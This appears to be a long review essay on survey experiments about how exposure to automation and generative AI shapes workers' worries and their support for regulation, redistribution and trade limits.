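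People may also change their minds about automation without changing their views on policy. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, gave about 7,500 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States a story about a firm that automates. Some read only about the costs, while others also read about benefits such as lower prices. A general description of the benefits raised the average rating of the firm's fairness from 3.23 to 3.68. It had no detectable effect on support for any of eight policies, including social spending, retraining and a tax on firms that replace workers with machines. But everyone read about job losses, so the experiment can't show whether the threat of losing work affects policy preferences.

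### Slowing the machines down

A threatened worker may prefer keeping her job to being insured against losing it, because she would lose her colleagues and status too, and benefits would replace only some of her pay. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, therefore asked about restricting technology as well as compensating workers. They surveyed 3,100 members of the Spanish workforce in November and December 2018.

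Of the respondents asked how new technology would affect their own job prospects, 53% expected a positive effect and 19% a negative one. Among those who answered the policy questions without any preamble, 66% wanted the government to speed up the adoption of technology at work, and fewer than 5% wanted the government to slow it down.

Workers' views on restriction differed clearly with the risk they perceived. On a scale from 0 (speed up a lot) to 1 (slow down a lot), the most pessimistic workers scored 0.28 higher than the most optimistic, after controls. That is slightly more than one step on the original five-point question, such as from "somewhat accelerate" to "neither", so some pessimists presumably wanted less acceleration rather than a slowdown. Pessimists were no more likely than optimists to want higher unemployment benefits or more social services, and the estimates for both were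 slightly negative.

Exposure mattered much less. Gallego and colleagues measured routine task intensity, as Thewissen and Rueda had, and found that it predicted none of the three policy preferences. They suggest their results may differ from Thewissen and Rueda's because they asked about particular kinds of spending instead of inequality, or because of conditions in Spain. They also asked how often people did ten tasks that are hard to automate, such as managing others or programming. On this measure, the most exposed workers scored 0.10 higher on support for slowing technology than the least exposed. When the researchers controlled for subjective risk, the difference fell to 0.05 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

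The survey used an experiment to test whether thinking about the threat changes which policies people want. Before the policy questions, a random third of respondents answered questions about new technology at work. These questions mentioned that it can destroy jobs and reduce wages, but can also create jobs and raise wages. Another third answered similar questions about trade, a sixth answered questions about the loss of animal and plant species, and the remaining sixth went straight to the policy questions.

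On average, the technology questions made people more favourable to slowing technology but had little effect on support for compensation. Only the technology group had answered the question about pessimism, so to find out whose views had changed, the researchers used a machine-learning model to predict each person's pessimism from their social background and political ideology. The change was concentrated among people the model classed as pessimists. This fits the idea that fear for one's own job leads to demands for restriction, but the predicted pessimists also differed from the optimists in other ways, such as education, which might explain their reaction.

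In the survey's policy questions, respondents who wanted better benefits or services had to accept higher taxes, while those who wanted slower technology did not have to give up anything. This wording left out the downsides of restriction, so the survey can't show that worried workers would still prefer it if they had to accept them.

Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, did mention costs. In spring 2023 they surveyed 3,500 people each in Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and Poland. They asked about six policies, including a tax on firms that use software, robots or algorithms to do their workers' jobs. Respondents generally favoured more regulation. Job exposure again did not predict who supported it, but perceived risk partly did.

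Support for a policy rose slightly among respondents who read that it would protect vulnerable workers, and fell by more among those who read about an economic cost. When people read both arguments, the cost outweighed the protection. Kuo and Gallego conclude that sociotropic arguments, which concern the country as a whole, move opinion more than arguments about who wins and loses. But the cost was lower growth and a less competitive country for only two of the six policies. For the other four, it was higher prices or worse service, which respondents would face themselves as customers. The result shows that people are less supportive of restrictions when they read about economic costs, but it is less clear whether they were thinking of the country or of themselves.

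### Blaming trade and immigrants

Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame?*, argues that automation makes workers insecure, and that many of them blame foreign competition and so demand limits on trade and immigration. A worker who wants tariffs for this reason has a pocketbook motive, even though tariffs won't protect her from a machine. Researchers who ask only about technology policy would miss this motive.

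There is good evidence that robots have hurt some workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered wages by about 0.5%. It is less certain that exposed workers notice the danger. In the Spanish survey, workers who did few hard-to-automate tasks were moderately more worried than others, but routine task intensity did not reliably predict worry. Wu cites an American poll in which two-thirds of people expected machines to do much of the work humans do today within fifty years, but four-fifths thought their own jobs would still exist.

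The evidence about whom workers blamed for their insecurity is circumstantial, because Wu used the 2016 American National Election Study, which did not measure this directly. Only three of the survey's 3,650 answers about the most important problem facing the country mentioned automation or technology. Politicians were giving voters other explanations, and imports and immigrants were central to the election. Hillary Clinton was the only major presidential candidate that year to acknowledge the challenge of automation, and her campaign website mentioned it six times.

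Wu matched about 1,800 workers' descriptions of their jobs to Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimates of how likely computers are to take over each occupation. Workers at higher risk were more hostile to trade agreements and immigration, even after controls for education, income, party, ethnocentrism and imports in their industry. Going from no risk to certain automation raised the odds of a more hostile answer by about 38% for trade (a coefficient of 0.32) and 58% for immigration (0.46). Risk had no clear relationship with views on offshoring (moving work abroad), perhaps because 70% of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

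Workers at risk from machines might also be at risk from imports, in which case they would be right to blame trade. Wu therefore repeated the analysis with only people whose work faces little foreign competition, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. The results were much the same, at 0.35 for trade and 0.50 for immigration.

This check is weaker than it looks, because the research on trade suggests that imports can indirectly hurt restaurant workers and teachers in factory towns. Restaurant servers can also compete directly with immigrants, even though imports can't replace their work. Some of the workers Wu describes as misattributing blame may therefore have had sound reasons for their views.

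Zhang's experiments also cast doubt on mistaken blame as the main reason for hostility to trade and immigration. If it were, learning that machines were the bigger threat should have made people less hostile, and it did not. Zhang suggested to Axios that feeling threatened by out-groups might explain support for Donald Trump better than economic anxiety does. Mistaken blame could still have helped to form this hostility, since people often keep an opinion after losing the reason for it. But Wu has shown only that exposure and hostility are correlated, and has not shown that mistaken blame links them.

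### Robots and votes

Exposure to machines seems to have affected how people vote. Gallego and colleagues cite several papers as finding more support for radical-right parties among workers vulnerable to automation. One is a 2019 study of manufacturing automation and voting in Western Europe by the political scientists Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig. In the United States, Frey and two co-authors linked exposure to robots with the swing to Trump in 2016.

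Machines can change votes even though news about them hardly changes the policies people ask for. A voter doesn't need to know why her prospects have worsened to vote against whoever is in power. She also has to choose from what the parties offer, and parties have offered far more on borders and trade than on automation. A clerk with no opinion about retraining or a robot tax may still vote for a party that promises to bring back the old economy. If Wu is right about blame, the clerk may also like that party's immigration policies.

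Studies of robots and voting compare people who have lived with different amounts of automation, often for years, whereas Zhang measured the effect of information people read during a survey. A worker whose wages have stagnated for a decade has had much longer to grow angry than someone who has just read about a risk. Still, votes are poor evidence of what people want done about technology, since radical-right parties differ from their rivals on many other issues.

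Wu gives several reasons for politicians who want to win over these workers to talk about foreign competition instead of machines. Most people like technology, and only 6.9% of Americans in a 2011 survey thought that more emphasis on developing it would be bad. A tariff or a stricter visa rule is also easier to explain to voters than a limit on useful machines, and foreigners are easier to present as opponents. A candidate who follows these incentives will encourage workers to blame imports for jobs lost to machines, and may win their votes without proposing any response to automation.

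## Experiments that show workers AI could do their jobs

In the earlier experiments on automation, reading about the threat from machines did little to change which policies people wanted. Chatbots allow a more direct test because researchers can show workers a program doing part of their own jobs. Researchers have tried warnings ranging from a forecast for the whole economy to a video of AI doing the respondent's main task. If pocketbook motives are strong, warnings closer to a person's own job should have more effect on which AI policies that person wants.

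### Forecasts for the whole economy

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, Menon and Zhang (2025) tested whether people react more strongly to AI when they expect it sooner. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", meaning machines able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast arrival date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no forecast.

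Respondents then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their views on policies including a universal basic income, retraining and limits on automation. Together, the three forecasts increased concern about technological unemployment but had no detectable effect on support for any of the policies. Forecasts with earlier dates generally had no more effect than those with later dates.

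According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, and the researchers suggest that people may have found it more believable than a warning of imminent change. That is plausible, but finding a significant effect in one group and not in another doesn't show that the two effects differ, and the 2060 result could be due to chance.

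The experiment could also have missed a small change in policy views. If the four groups were about the same size, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be four to five percentage points, even after combining the three forecast groups.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, had a much larger sample and did find an effect. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote AI.

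Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Reading the pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and reading the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Those who read the pessimistic statement were also 12.1 percentage points more likely to give job losses as an argument. But the groups did not differ significantly in their estimates of their own chance of losing a job to the technology within five years. Battiston and colleagues conclude that their results fit concern for the nation as a whole better than self-interest.

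This is fairly good evidence that policy preferences follow concern for the nation as a whole, though there are other explanations. The question about respondents' own jobs came at the end of the survey, when they may have remembered the statement less clearly. The pessimistic politician had also promised to protect workers, so some people may have been agreeing with a proposal they had just read.

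It is also unclear what kind of intervention people wanted. The optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements all slightly increased support for regulation and redistribution, by similar amounts. Support for taxing robots, however, was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. A follow-up survey of 2,991 of the respondents about two months later found no remaining differences in policy views.

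Worry about the national workforce may affect people's politics without making them demand policies such as restrictions on AI. University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that people who thought AI was destroying more jobs than it created became less satisfied with democracy and took less part in political debates about future technology.

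### News about one's own kind of work

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, made the threat more personal. They gave some people information about how technology would affect routine, repetitive work, and gave others information about its effect on white-collar work that involves thinking. They compared both groups with a placebo group. (A placebo group normally reads something unrelated, so that the mere act of reading can't explain a difference.)

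They expected news about anyone's job to raise support for regulation, and news about the respondent's own type of job to raise it further. Suppose 50% of the placebo group favours regulation, compared with 54% of people who read about the other type of work and 60% of those who read about their own. The first four points of the increase would suggest concern for other people, and the next six would suggest self-interest.

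Even with results like these, the two motives would overlap. An accountant who reads about warehouse robots may decide that accountants are next, while one who reads about accounting software may think mostly of younger colleagues.

The news had only modest effects on average, but respondents who knew more about technology reacted strongly and in the way Heinrich and Witko had predicted. This may be because people need some knowledge to see what a report about AI means for them, as Rho and Tomz found for trade.

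But the experiment didn't randomly assign knowledge of technology. People who have it may also have more education or more exposed jobs, or they may read such news more carefully. Battiston and colleagues tested respondents' knowledge of AI and found that it made no significant difference to how they reacted to the politician's statements. Those statements were about the economy in general, so the two results are compatible if knowledge mainly helps people connect news to their own work.

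### A video of one's own main task

The most direct of these experiments used a demonstration instead of written warnings. *What if you see it* (Gallego, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the United States, in 98 occupations exposed to generative AI. A random group watched a video of ChatGPT performing the most frequent core task in their occupation, with no comment on whether this was good or bad for them.

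In an earlier summary of *What if you see it*, Anelli explains why these workers might react differently from those displaced by robots. Workers displaced by routine automation often didn't know what had put their jobs at risk. Many of those exposed to chatbots are highly educated, so they may find it easier to connect trouble at work with a policy that addresses it. They have also spent years acquiring specialised skills, which they have a strong reason to protect.

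On average, workers who watched the video became more optimistic about the technology's impact, although a substantial share felt more threatened. *What if you see it* (Gallego 2026), a more recent summary, reports that workers who felt more threatened because of the video became more supportive of AI regulation, taxes on automation, limits on trade, and codetermination, which gives employees a say in how a company is run. Workers who became more optimistic because of the video became less supportive of these policies.

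An average could conceal this. Suppose the video makes 30 of every 100 workers feel more threatened, makes 50 feel more optimistic and doesn't affect the other 20. If support for regulation rises by 20 points among the threatened and falls by 12 points among the optimistic, the average change is zero (0.3 × 20 − 0.5 × 12 = 0). A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the video had no effect.

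It is hard to tell who belongs to which group. A worker who feels threatened after watching the video might have felt just as threatened without it, and nobody can observe how she would have felt in that case. The researchers used principal stratification, which estimates effects within groups defined by how people would respond to a treatment. Because researchers must infer who is in each group, the results generally depend on assumptions beyond random assignment.

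The summaries differ about redistribution. The December 2025 summary lists it among the policies that threatened workers came to support more. The April 2026 summary reports effects mainly on support for new AI policies, not traditional welfare policies. Battiston and colleagues also say the experiment affected support for restrictions but not for classic redistribution. If the later account is right, the result matches the earlier Spanish survey, in which workers who were pessimistic about technology wanted to slow it down but did not want higher unemployment benefits.

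Anelli's point about skills could explain this preference. Unemployment benefits replace some of a translator's lost income, but they don't make her training valuable again. A tax on automation might, if it kept human translators competitive. Support for trade limits is harder to explain this way, since a tariff wouldn't stop her employer from using ChatGPT. Threatened workers also became warmer toward "backlash" parties, so some of the reaction may be a more general protest.

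Threatened workers who support "AI regulation" may also have workplace AI rules in mind, not AI safety regulation.

### Why a demonstration might work better than a forecast

Workers have to rely on experts when they read a forecast, but they can judge a video of AI doing their own task for themselves. They know what good work looks like and can see which parts the program does well. This may also explain why many viewers became more optimistic, since one worker can see a replacement in the same demonstration where another sees a way to finish a tedious job faster.

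People can also read a forecast and assume that others will lose their jobs. Ipsos' *What workers are saying about AI* reports that workers are much less negative about AI's effect on their own line of work than on the workforce as a whole, and that most don't expect to lose their jobs to it. Many people may also have heard the general warning before. In the group that read no political statement, 66% already thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. These people learn little from another prediction of job losses, but a video about their own occupation may be new to them.

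However, the experiments differ in several other ways that might each explain the results, most importantly in how the researchers analysed them. Menon and Zhang's policy finding is an average across everyone who read a forecast, while the video experiment's striking findings concern groups that moved in opposite directions. A fair comparison would use the same kind of estimate for both. Still, it is less likely that the forecasts had no effect because opposite reactions cancelled out, since a prediction that AI will replace workers probably makes few readers more optimistic.

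The choice of policies explains part of the difference. Menon and Zhang asked about basic income and retraining, which are forms of compensation, and the video doesn't seem to have had much effect on support for traditional welfare policies either. But Menon and Zhang also asked about limits on automation, which are close to what the threatened workers in the video experiment wanted, and found no effect on support for those.

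The difference in samples may matter more. Menon and Zhang surveyed American adults, some of whom presumably had no job to lose or did work that a chatbot can't do, while the video experiment included only workers in exposed occupations. As in the research on trade, an average across all adults can hide a strong reaction among the few with much at stake. A forecast shown only to exposed workers might have had more effect.

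Timing is another possible explanation. In March 2024 ChatGPT was less than a year and a half old, and many respondents would have had little experience of it. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than a third of American workers had adopted generative AI by the end of 2025. People might take a forecast more seriously after using AI themselves. But Battiston and colleagues changed people's views with written statements about seven months after Menon and Zhang's survey, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

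Learning about their own exposure doesn't always change what people plan to do, either. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar told German tax advisers how much of the work in their firms could be automated. The advisers had underestimated this share, and they raised their estimates of the risk, especially for routine roles. They did not change their short-term hiring plans, and they became more optimistic about productivity and their finances. These advisers were employers, who can profit from automating other people's work, so their employees might have reacted less positively.

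A better test would randomly assign workers in the same occupations to read a written forecast, watch a video of AI doing a task from their own job, or watch one of AI doing a task from a different occupation. If both videos had the same effect, seeing what AI can do would matter more than seeing one's own job threatened. Having people use ChatGPT for work tasks, as Haslberger and colleagues did, gives them more direct experience of AI than a video does.

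### Fear for oneself and fear for the country

Even the video experiment can't show that threatened workers were thinking only of themselves. An accountant who watches ChatGPT prepare accounts may want regulation for the sake of other office workers. Workers who became optimistic grew less supportive of regulation, but this doesn't show purely personal motives either, because they may have become more hopeful about the country too.

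The political statements, by contrast, changed demand for intervention without changing the average estimate of respondents' own risk. But that average may have stayed the same because some people became more afraid while others were reassured. People can also worry about their pay, or about a son or daughter starting work, without expecting to lose their own jobs. To separate self-interest from concern for the country, researchers would need to measure beliefs about both personal and national effects, and find a treatment that changes one belief without the other.

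Watching a video is also very different from losing a job, because viewers still have their wages when they answer the policy questions and their employers may have no plans to replace them. People who are out of work may care much more about unemployment benefits than about a tax on automation, so the weak effects on support for the welfare state may not apply to those whom AI has displaced. The experiments also do not show what happens when neighbours and colleagues lose their jobs at the same time, which seems to matter in places hit by imports.

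Some effects may also be brief, as those of the political statements were, although a busy political period, including an American presidential election, came between the two surveys. A worker who sees AI take over more of her tasks every month might change her views for longer.

### The 2026 trials

Researchers have designed further experiments, but the results are not yet public. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, listed on a conference programme for April 2026, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about the risk of automation in their own jobs, then measures their economic anxiety and support for public policies.

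Correcting workers' beliefs about their own risk could reassure some and alarm others. Hartley and colleagues found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. If self-interest drives policy preferences, workers who learn that their risk is lower than they thought should want less restriction on AI. Testing this would be useful, but it requires a credible estimate of the risk of job loss in each occupation, which exposure scores don't provide.

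Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned a trial with 1,500 people for June 2026. Participants would watch one of three educational videos: one on how technology can replace human labour, one on how it can make workers more productive and raise their wages, or a control video on an unrelated idea in economics. Because people would be randomly assigned to the pessimistic or the optimistic message, the researchers wouldn't have to infer which way a neutral video had pushed them.

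Bottan and Preuss also planned to measure people's personal expectations separately from their beliefs about the labour market and the wider economy, along with their support for redistribution and AI regulation. The results could therefore show whether policy views change with people's personal expectations or with their view of the country. But the videos teach general economics and don't show the viewer's own job. With about 500 people per video, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about six points, so the trial could easily miss an effect as large as that of the pessimistic political statement.

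Angei (2025), in *Perceptions on AI in the Italian labor market*, describes a planned Italian trial that will measure behavior as well as stated views. It will survey about 2,100 employees aged 18 to 60 and ask whether they would sign a symbolic petition for policymakers to regulate AI's impact. Signing takes slightly more commitment than answering a survey question, but much less than joining a strike or changing one's vote.

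## Workers exposed to AI who expect to gain from it

On average, workers who watched ChatGPT do their main task became more optimistic about the technology. If most exposed workers expect to gain from AI, self-interest should make them want fewer limits on it than other people do and care little about benefits they don't expect to claim. Research in Britain and the rest of Western Europe has produced mixed evidence for this pattern.

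### Doing work tasks with ChatGPT

In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults. All of them had ChatGPT accounts, but only 30% used it weekly and 23% said they never used it. Everyone did three short tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex text. The researchers asked 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT for the tasks and the other 537 to work without it.

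They had preregistered three predictions based on the risk-insurance argument that people who feel at risk from technology want more protection from the state. They expected ChatGPT users to fear more for their jobs, think worse of AI and want more social policy. Only the prediction about social policy was right.

Users were no more likely than the control group to think that a machine, or a person with better technological skills, would take their job within five years. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think that AI benefits people like them and does more good than harm. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. But they favoured government help for workers more than the control group did. This effect was clearest for training, and borderline for guaranteed jobs and for a reasonable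 standard of living for the unemployed. Users also placed themselves further to the political left.

In the version published in 2025, Haslberger and colleagues claim more narrowly that using ChatGPT strengthens support for "activating" social policy, meaning help with finding work or keeping skills up to date.

### Concern for others, or something else

Haslberger and colleagues think users came to expect gains for themselves and disruption for others, so they wanted the state to help people who lose out through no fault of their own. They call this a sociotropic response. It can be self-interested, because mass unemployment also harms people who keep their jobs. As an example, they cite research in which fear of crime made rich people in unequal regions more supportive of redistribution.

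The researchers acknowledge that they did not register this explanation before the survey. This matters because researchers who already know the results can nearly always find an explanation that fits them. Since the insurance argument predicts the same policy answers, the main evidence for the sociotropic explanation is that users didn't become more afraid for their own jobs. The survey had no question about whether other people would lose their jobs.

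The best evidence of what people were thinking comes from a final question, which asked them to write what they thought was most important in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. If using ChatGPT had made people worry about other workers, they should have written more about job losses and government intervention. ChatGPT users wrote slightly less about these and slightly more about the limitations of AI, with both differences just over one percentage point of the average answer. The researchers suggest that users thought large-scale intervention was less likely to be necessary, but that does not easily explain why they wanted more of it. The researchers also discarded 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, 37 of them from the group using it, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly random.

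A simpler explanation for the training result is that users wanted training for themselves. People who have just found ChatGPT useful may want to get better at it, and the survey asked about training for "everyone who wants to upgrade their skills". They would then have a pocketbook motive without fearing for their jobs.

Fear may also have contributed, because the results differed between groups in ways the averages don't show. Among people without a university degree, 14% of those who used ChatGPT thought they would probably lose their job to someone with better technological skills, compared with 6% of the control group. The rise in support for benefits and guaranteed jobs was concentrated among people without a degree. Among women, the share with this fear fell from 13% to 7%, and support for unemployment benefits fell by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Among men, the share rose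 from 8% to 10%, and support for benefits rose by about 0.3 points.

In each case, support for benefits moved in the same direction as fear for one's own job, as the insurance argument predicts. These groups are small and the researchers compared several of them, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But the differences make it hard to conclude from the unchanged average that self-interest didn't matter. Haslberger and colleagues don't dismiss self-interest either. They think people can't yet form views based on it because it is unclear who will win and lose from AI.

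### Who expects to gain

Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, asked a representative sample in Great Britain about the risks and opportunities that AI would bring to their own work. Of the workers, 10% expected to gain from AI and 24% expected to lose. Their expectations were related to the exposure scores that experts give to occupations, but also to their education, gender, age and sector.

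Green and colleagues found similar support for redistribution among workers who expect to gain from AI and those who expect to lose. If people wanted redistribution mainly as insurance, those who expect to lose should support it more. The two groups did differ on investment in education and training, and on immigration. Exposure scores could not explain these patterns.

American workers seem more hopeful about their own careers than British workers. In *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports a survey of more than 1,500 American workers. Of these, 31% saw AI as an opportunity for their career, 24% saw it as a threat, and 38% expected little difference. The survey questions differed from the British ones, so there may be no real difference between the countries.

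The political scientist Ranjit Lall argues that exposure to AI could make people less keen on redistribution. He reasons that redistribution costs people more as their pay rises, and is worth more to them as their risk of losing work rises. Suppose a 3% tax on wages pays $15,000 to anyone who loses a job. An analyst who earns $50,000 and has a 10% chance of losing her job pays $1,500 and gets back $1,500 on average. If AI raises her pay to $60,000 and her risk to 11%, she pays $1,800 and gets back $1,650, so she now loses money on average even though her job is less safe.

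In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall (2026) tested the argument with surveys and an experiment in Western Europe. People in more exposed occupations were more supportive of the mainstream right and less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, which increasingly favours welfare spending. This fits the argument, but the occupational pattern alone can't show that expectations about AI are the cause, because well-paid professionals hold many of the most exposed jobs and have long had financial reasons to dislike redistribution.

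Another researcher's paper, *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?*, reports a different result for the radical right. In surveys from 26 European countries, support for radical-right parties was higher among workers more exposed to AI. The paper measured exposure by comparing the tasks in each occupation with what patented AI technologies can do. Because patents cover many kinds of AI besides chatbots, this measure may classify different workers as exposed than Lall's does. The surveys also predate ChatGPT. Neither researcher's main findings concern limits on AI, and a worker who opposes higher taxes may still want strict rules for AI developers.

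### Worry about other people's jobs

More people worry about AI's effect on jobs in general than about its effect on their own. In EIG's survey, 42% of workers saw AI as a threat to the availability or quality of jobs, while 24% saw it as a threat to their own career.

More recent polls show a similar gap. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey of the British public that included 1,215 workers. Of these workers, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, while 38% worried that AI would replace them. The same people answered both questions on the same scale, so differences in wording or sample are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

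Graduates were more worried than other workers about being replaced (45% against 34%), but also more excited about AI making their job easier or more interesting (41% against 28%). Workers can evidently expect to gain from AI and also fear it. A lawyer, for example, may enjoy handing her dullest work to a chatbot and still worry that her firm will need fewer lawyers.

Americans have grown more worried about AI's effect on both jobs in general and their own jobs, but more of them still worry about jobs in general. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% of adults in March 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share of employed people concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%.

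Both beliefs could be accurate, so the gap isn't necessarily wishful thinking. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten workers could also be right that their own job was safe. The gap does show that fear of losing their current job can't be the pocketbook motive for most people who expect national job losses. They may still fear lower pay or worry about what work their children will find.

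General pessimism also seems to affect views of AI. In EIG's survey, workers who thought good jobs were hard to find, who were dissatisfied with their careers or who thought America no longer valued hard work were 18 to 26 points more likely to see AI as a threat to jobs. They were also more worried about their own careers, though the differences were smaller. Some apparent judgements about AI may therefore reflect views people already held about the economy.

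### From worry about others to worry about oneself

In *Substance or Spectacle?*, the economist George Ford (2026) studied how closely the two worries go together, using answers from about 5,100 American workers surveyed by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Pew had asked them whether AI would have a major impact on workers generally over the next twenty years, and whether it would have one on them personally.

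Ford's "translation rate" compares workers who expect AI to have a major impact on workers generally with those who don't. It is the difference between the two groups in the share who expect a major impact on themselves, after controls for characteristics such as age, income and industry. A rate of 1 would mean the two expectations always went together, and a rate of 0 would mean they were unrelated. With the survey's own weights, the rate was about 0.39 for light users of AI and 0.51 for heavy users.

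Ford also reweighted the light users to resemble the heavy users in these characteristics, and the rates hardly changed. Among light users who expected a major impact on workers generally, 49% expected one on themselves, compared with 9% of those who did not, which gives a rate of 0.40. Among heavy users the shares were 59% and 9%, for a rate of 0.50. (At one point Ford gives the rates as 0.49 and 0.59, but these are the shares among workers who expected a major general impact.)

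Ford considers three explanations for the gap between personal and general concern. If people feel little personal concern because AI is abstract to them, using it should raise the rate of personal concern. If they are motivated to reassure themselves, heavy users should treat AI's mistakes as proof that their jobs are safe, and the rate should fall. If people tend to think bad things happen to others, use should make no difference. Ford concludes that the first explanation fits best, and that the gap will close as more people use AI.

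That conclusion may be too strong for such old data. Pew conducted the survey from 12 to 18 December 2022, less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 35% of the workers said they used AI several times a day or almost constantly, so most of them must have had other kinds of AI in mind. The questions also asked about a "major impact", which could be good or bad. Ford treats the answers as concern, so a programmer who expected AI to double her output would count as concerned. Heavy users may also have had more exposed jobs, or may have used AI more because they already thought it mattered to their work. Ford accepts that the data can't rule out these explanations.

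EIG found that workers who didn't use AI were 31 points more likely than users to see it as a threat to jobs, and 18 points more likely to see it as a threat to their own career. This is compatible with Ford's finding, because EIG measured how many people worry, while Ford measured how strongly one expectation predicts the other. An invented example shows how users can worry less and still have the higher translation rate.

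| | 100 non-users | 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about jobs nationally | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, also worried about their own job | 24 | 15 |
| Not worried about jobs nationally | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, worried about their own job | 4 | 7 |
| All worried about their own job | 28 | 22 |

Non-users worry more than users about both the nation and themselves. Among non-users, 40% of those with the national worry also have the personal one, compared with 10% of the rest, so their translation rate is 0.3. Among users, the shares are 50% and 10%, so the rate is 0.4.

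Other surveys also contradict EIG on the level of worry, so this doesn't settle whether using AI makes people more afraid. Hartley and colleagues found that Americans who used generative AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25%, compared with 18% among those who didn't. Perceived risk was 3.2 percentage points higher for each extra ten hours of weekly use, even among workers in the same broad occupation. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that frequent users were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that their jobs would disappear within five years.

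How people use AI probably explains part of the disagreement. EIG counted anyone who used AI in their work or personal life, even if they never used it at work. Hartley and colleagues asked about use at work, and found that more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming and technology design, while less fearful users were more likely to use it for writing (49% against 34%). This may be because AI can do most of a programmer's job but only a small part of the job of a manager who uses it to draft emails.

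People who dislike AI may also avoid using it, which would make non-users look more worried. The British experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to use ChatGPT. Using it improved their opinion of AI and left their average fear unchanged. But participants spent only about half an hour on the whole survey. Such a short trial may show people how AI can help them, but not how much of their work it can do without them, which they learn over months of using it on the job.

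### If exposed workers' expectations turned

There is little sign so far that AI has caused widespread job losses. Hartley and colleagues compared American occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT. In occupations where the predicted share of workers using generative AI was ten percentage points higher, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations and the share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

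The estimates rule out a relative fall in postings of more than about 8%, but they allow a rise of up to 0.37 percentage points in the share of workers who move from a job into unemployment each month. That share is typically about 1.1%, so this would be an increase of a third. Using a different exposure score, from the AI company Anthropic, Hartley and colleagues find a statistically significant 11% fall in postings. They distrust that result because the score depends on where people use AI, and firms that were already cutting costs may have adopted it fastest. They also cite several papers that find losses among young and entry-level workers. Their postings data end in February 2025 and their unemployment data in late 2025, so any effects of newer models would not appear.

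Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a more recent poll of 1,250 employed people. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, while 6% had moved into a role that AI created and 9% had received a promotion linked to it. The poll left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another, so 3% is probably too low.

Workers' expectations can worsen before their jobs disappear, and may already be worsening. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025), a summary of the ChatGPT experiment, raises the possibility that people will see more risk to their own jobs as more companies adopt AI.

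If Lall is right, exposed workers who lost confidence would become more supportive of redistribution. The analyst in the example above would benefit from the scheme again once her risk passed 12%, even at her higher salary. Green and colleagues' results suggest a smaller change, since expected winners and losers in Britain already have similar views on redistribution. The experiment in which workers watched ChatGPT do their main task suggests that those who lost confidence would be more likely to support restricting AI.

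A fall in workers' confidence about their own jobs would also help to separate personal fear from concern for the country, because Americans' view of the national job market is already so bleak that it can't get much worse. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey published in October, 83% of adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, yet half of workers were highly confident that they could adapt their skills to changes in their current job. If that confidence fell and demand for restrictions on AI rose with it, personal fear would be a likely cause, especially if the same people changed their minds on both. If demand stayed the same, that would suggest people had been thinking mainly of the country. Researchers would need to interview the same workers repeatedly and ask how strongly they feel about national job losses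 as well as whether they expect them.

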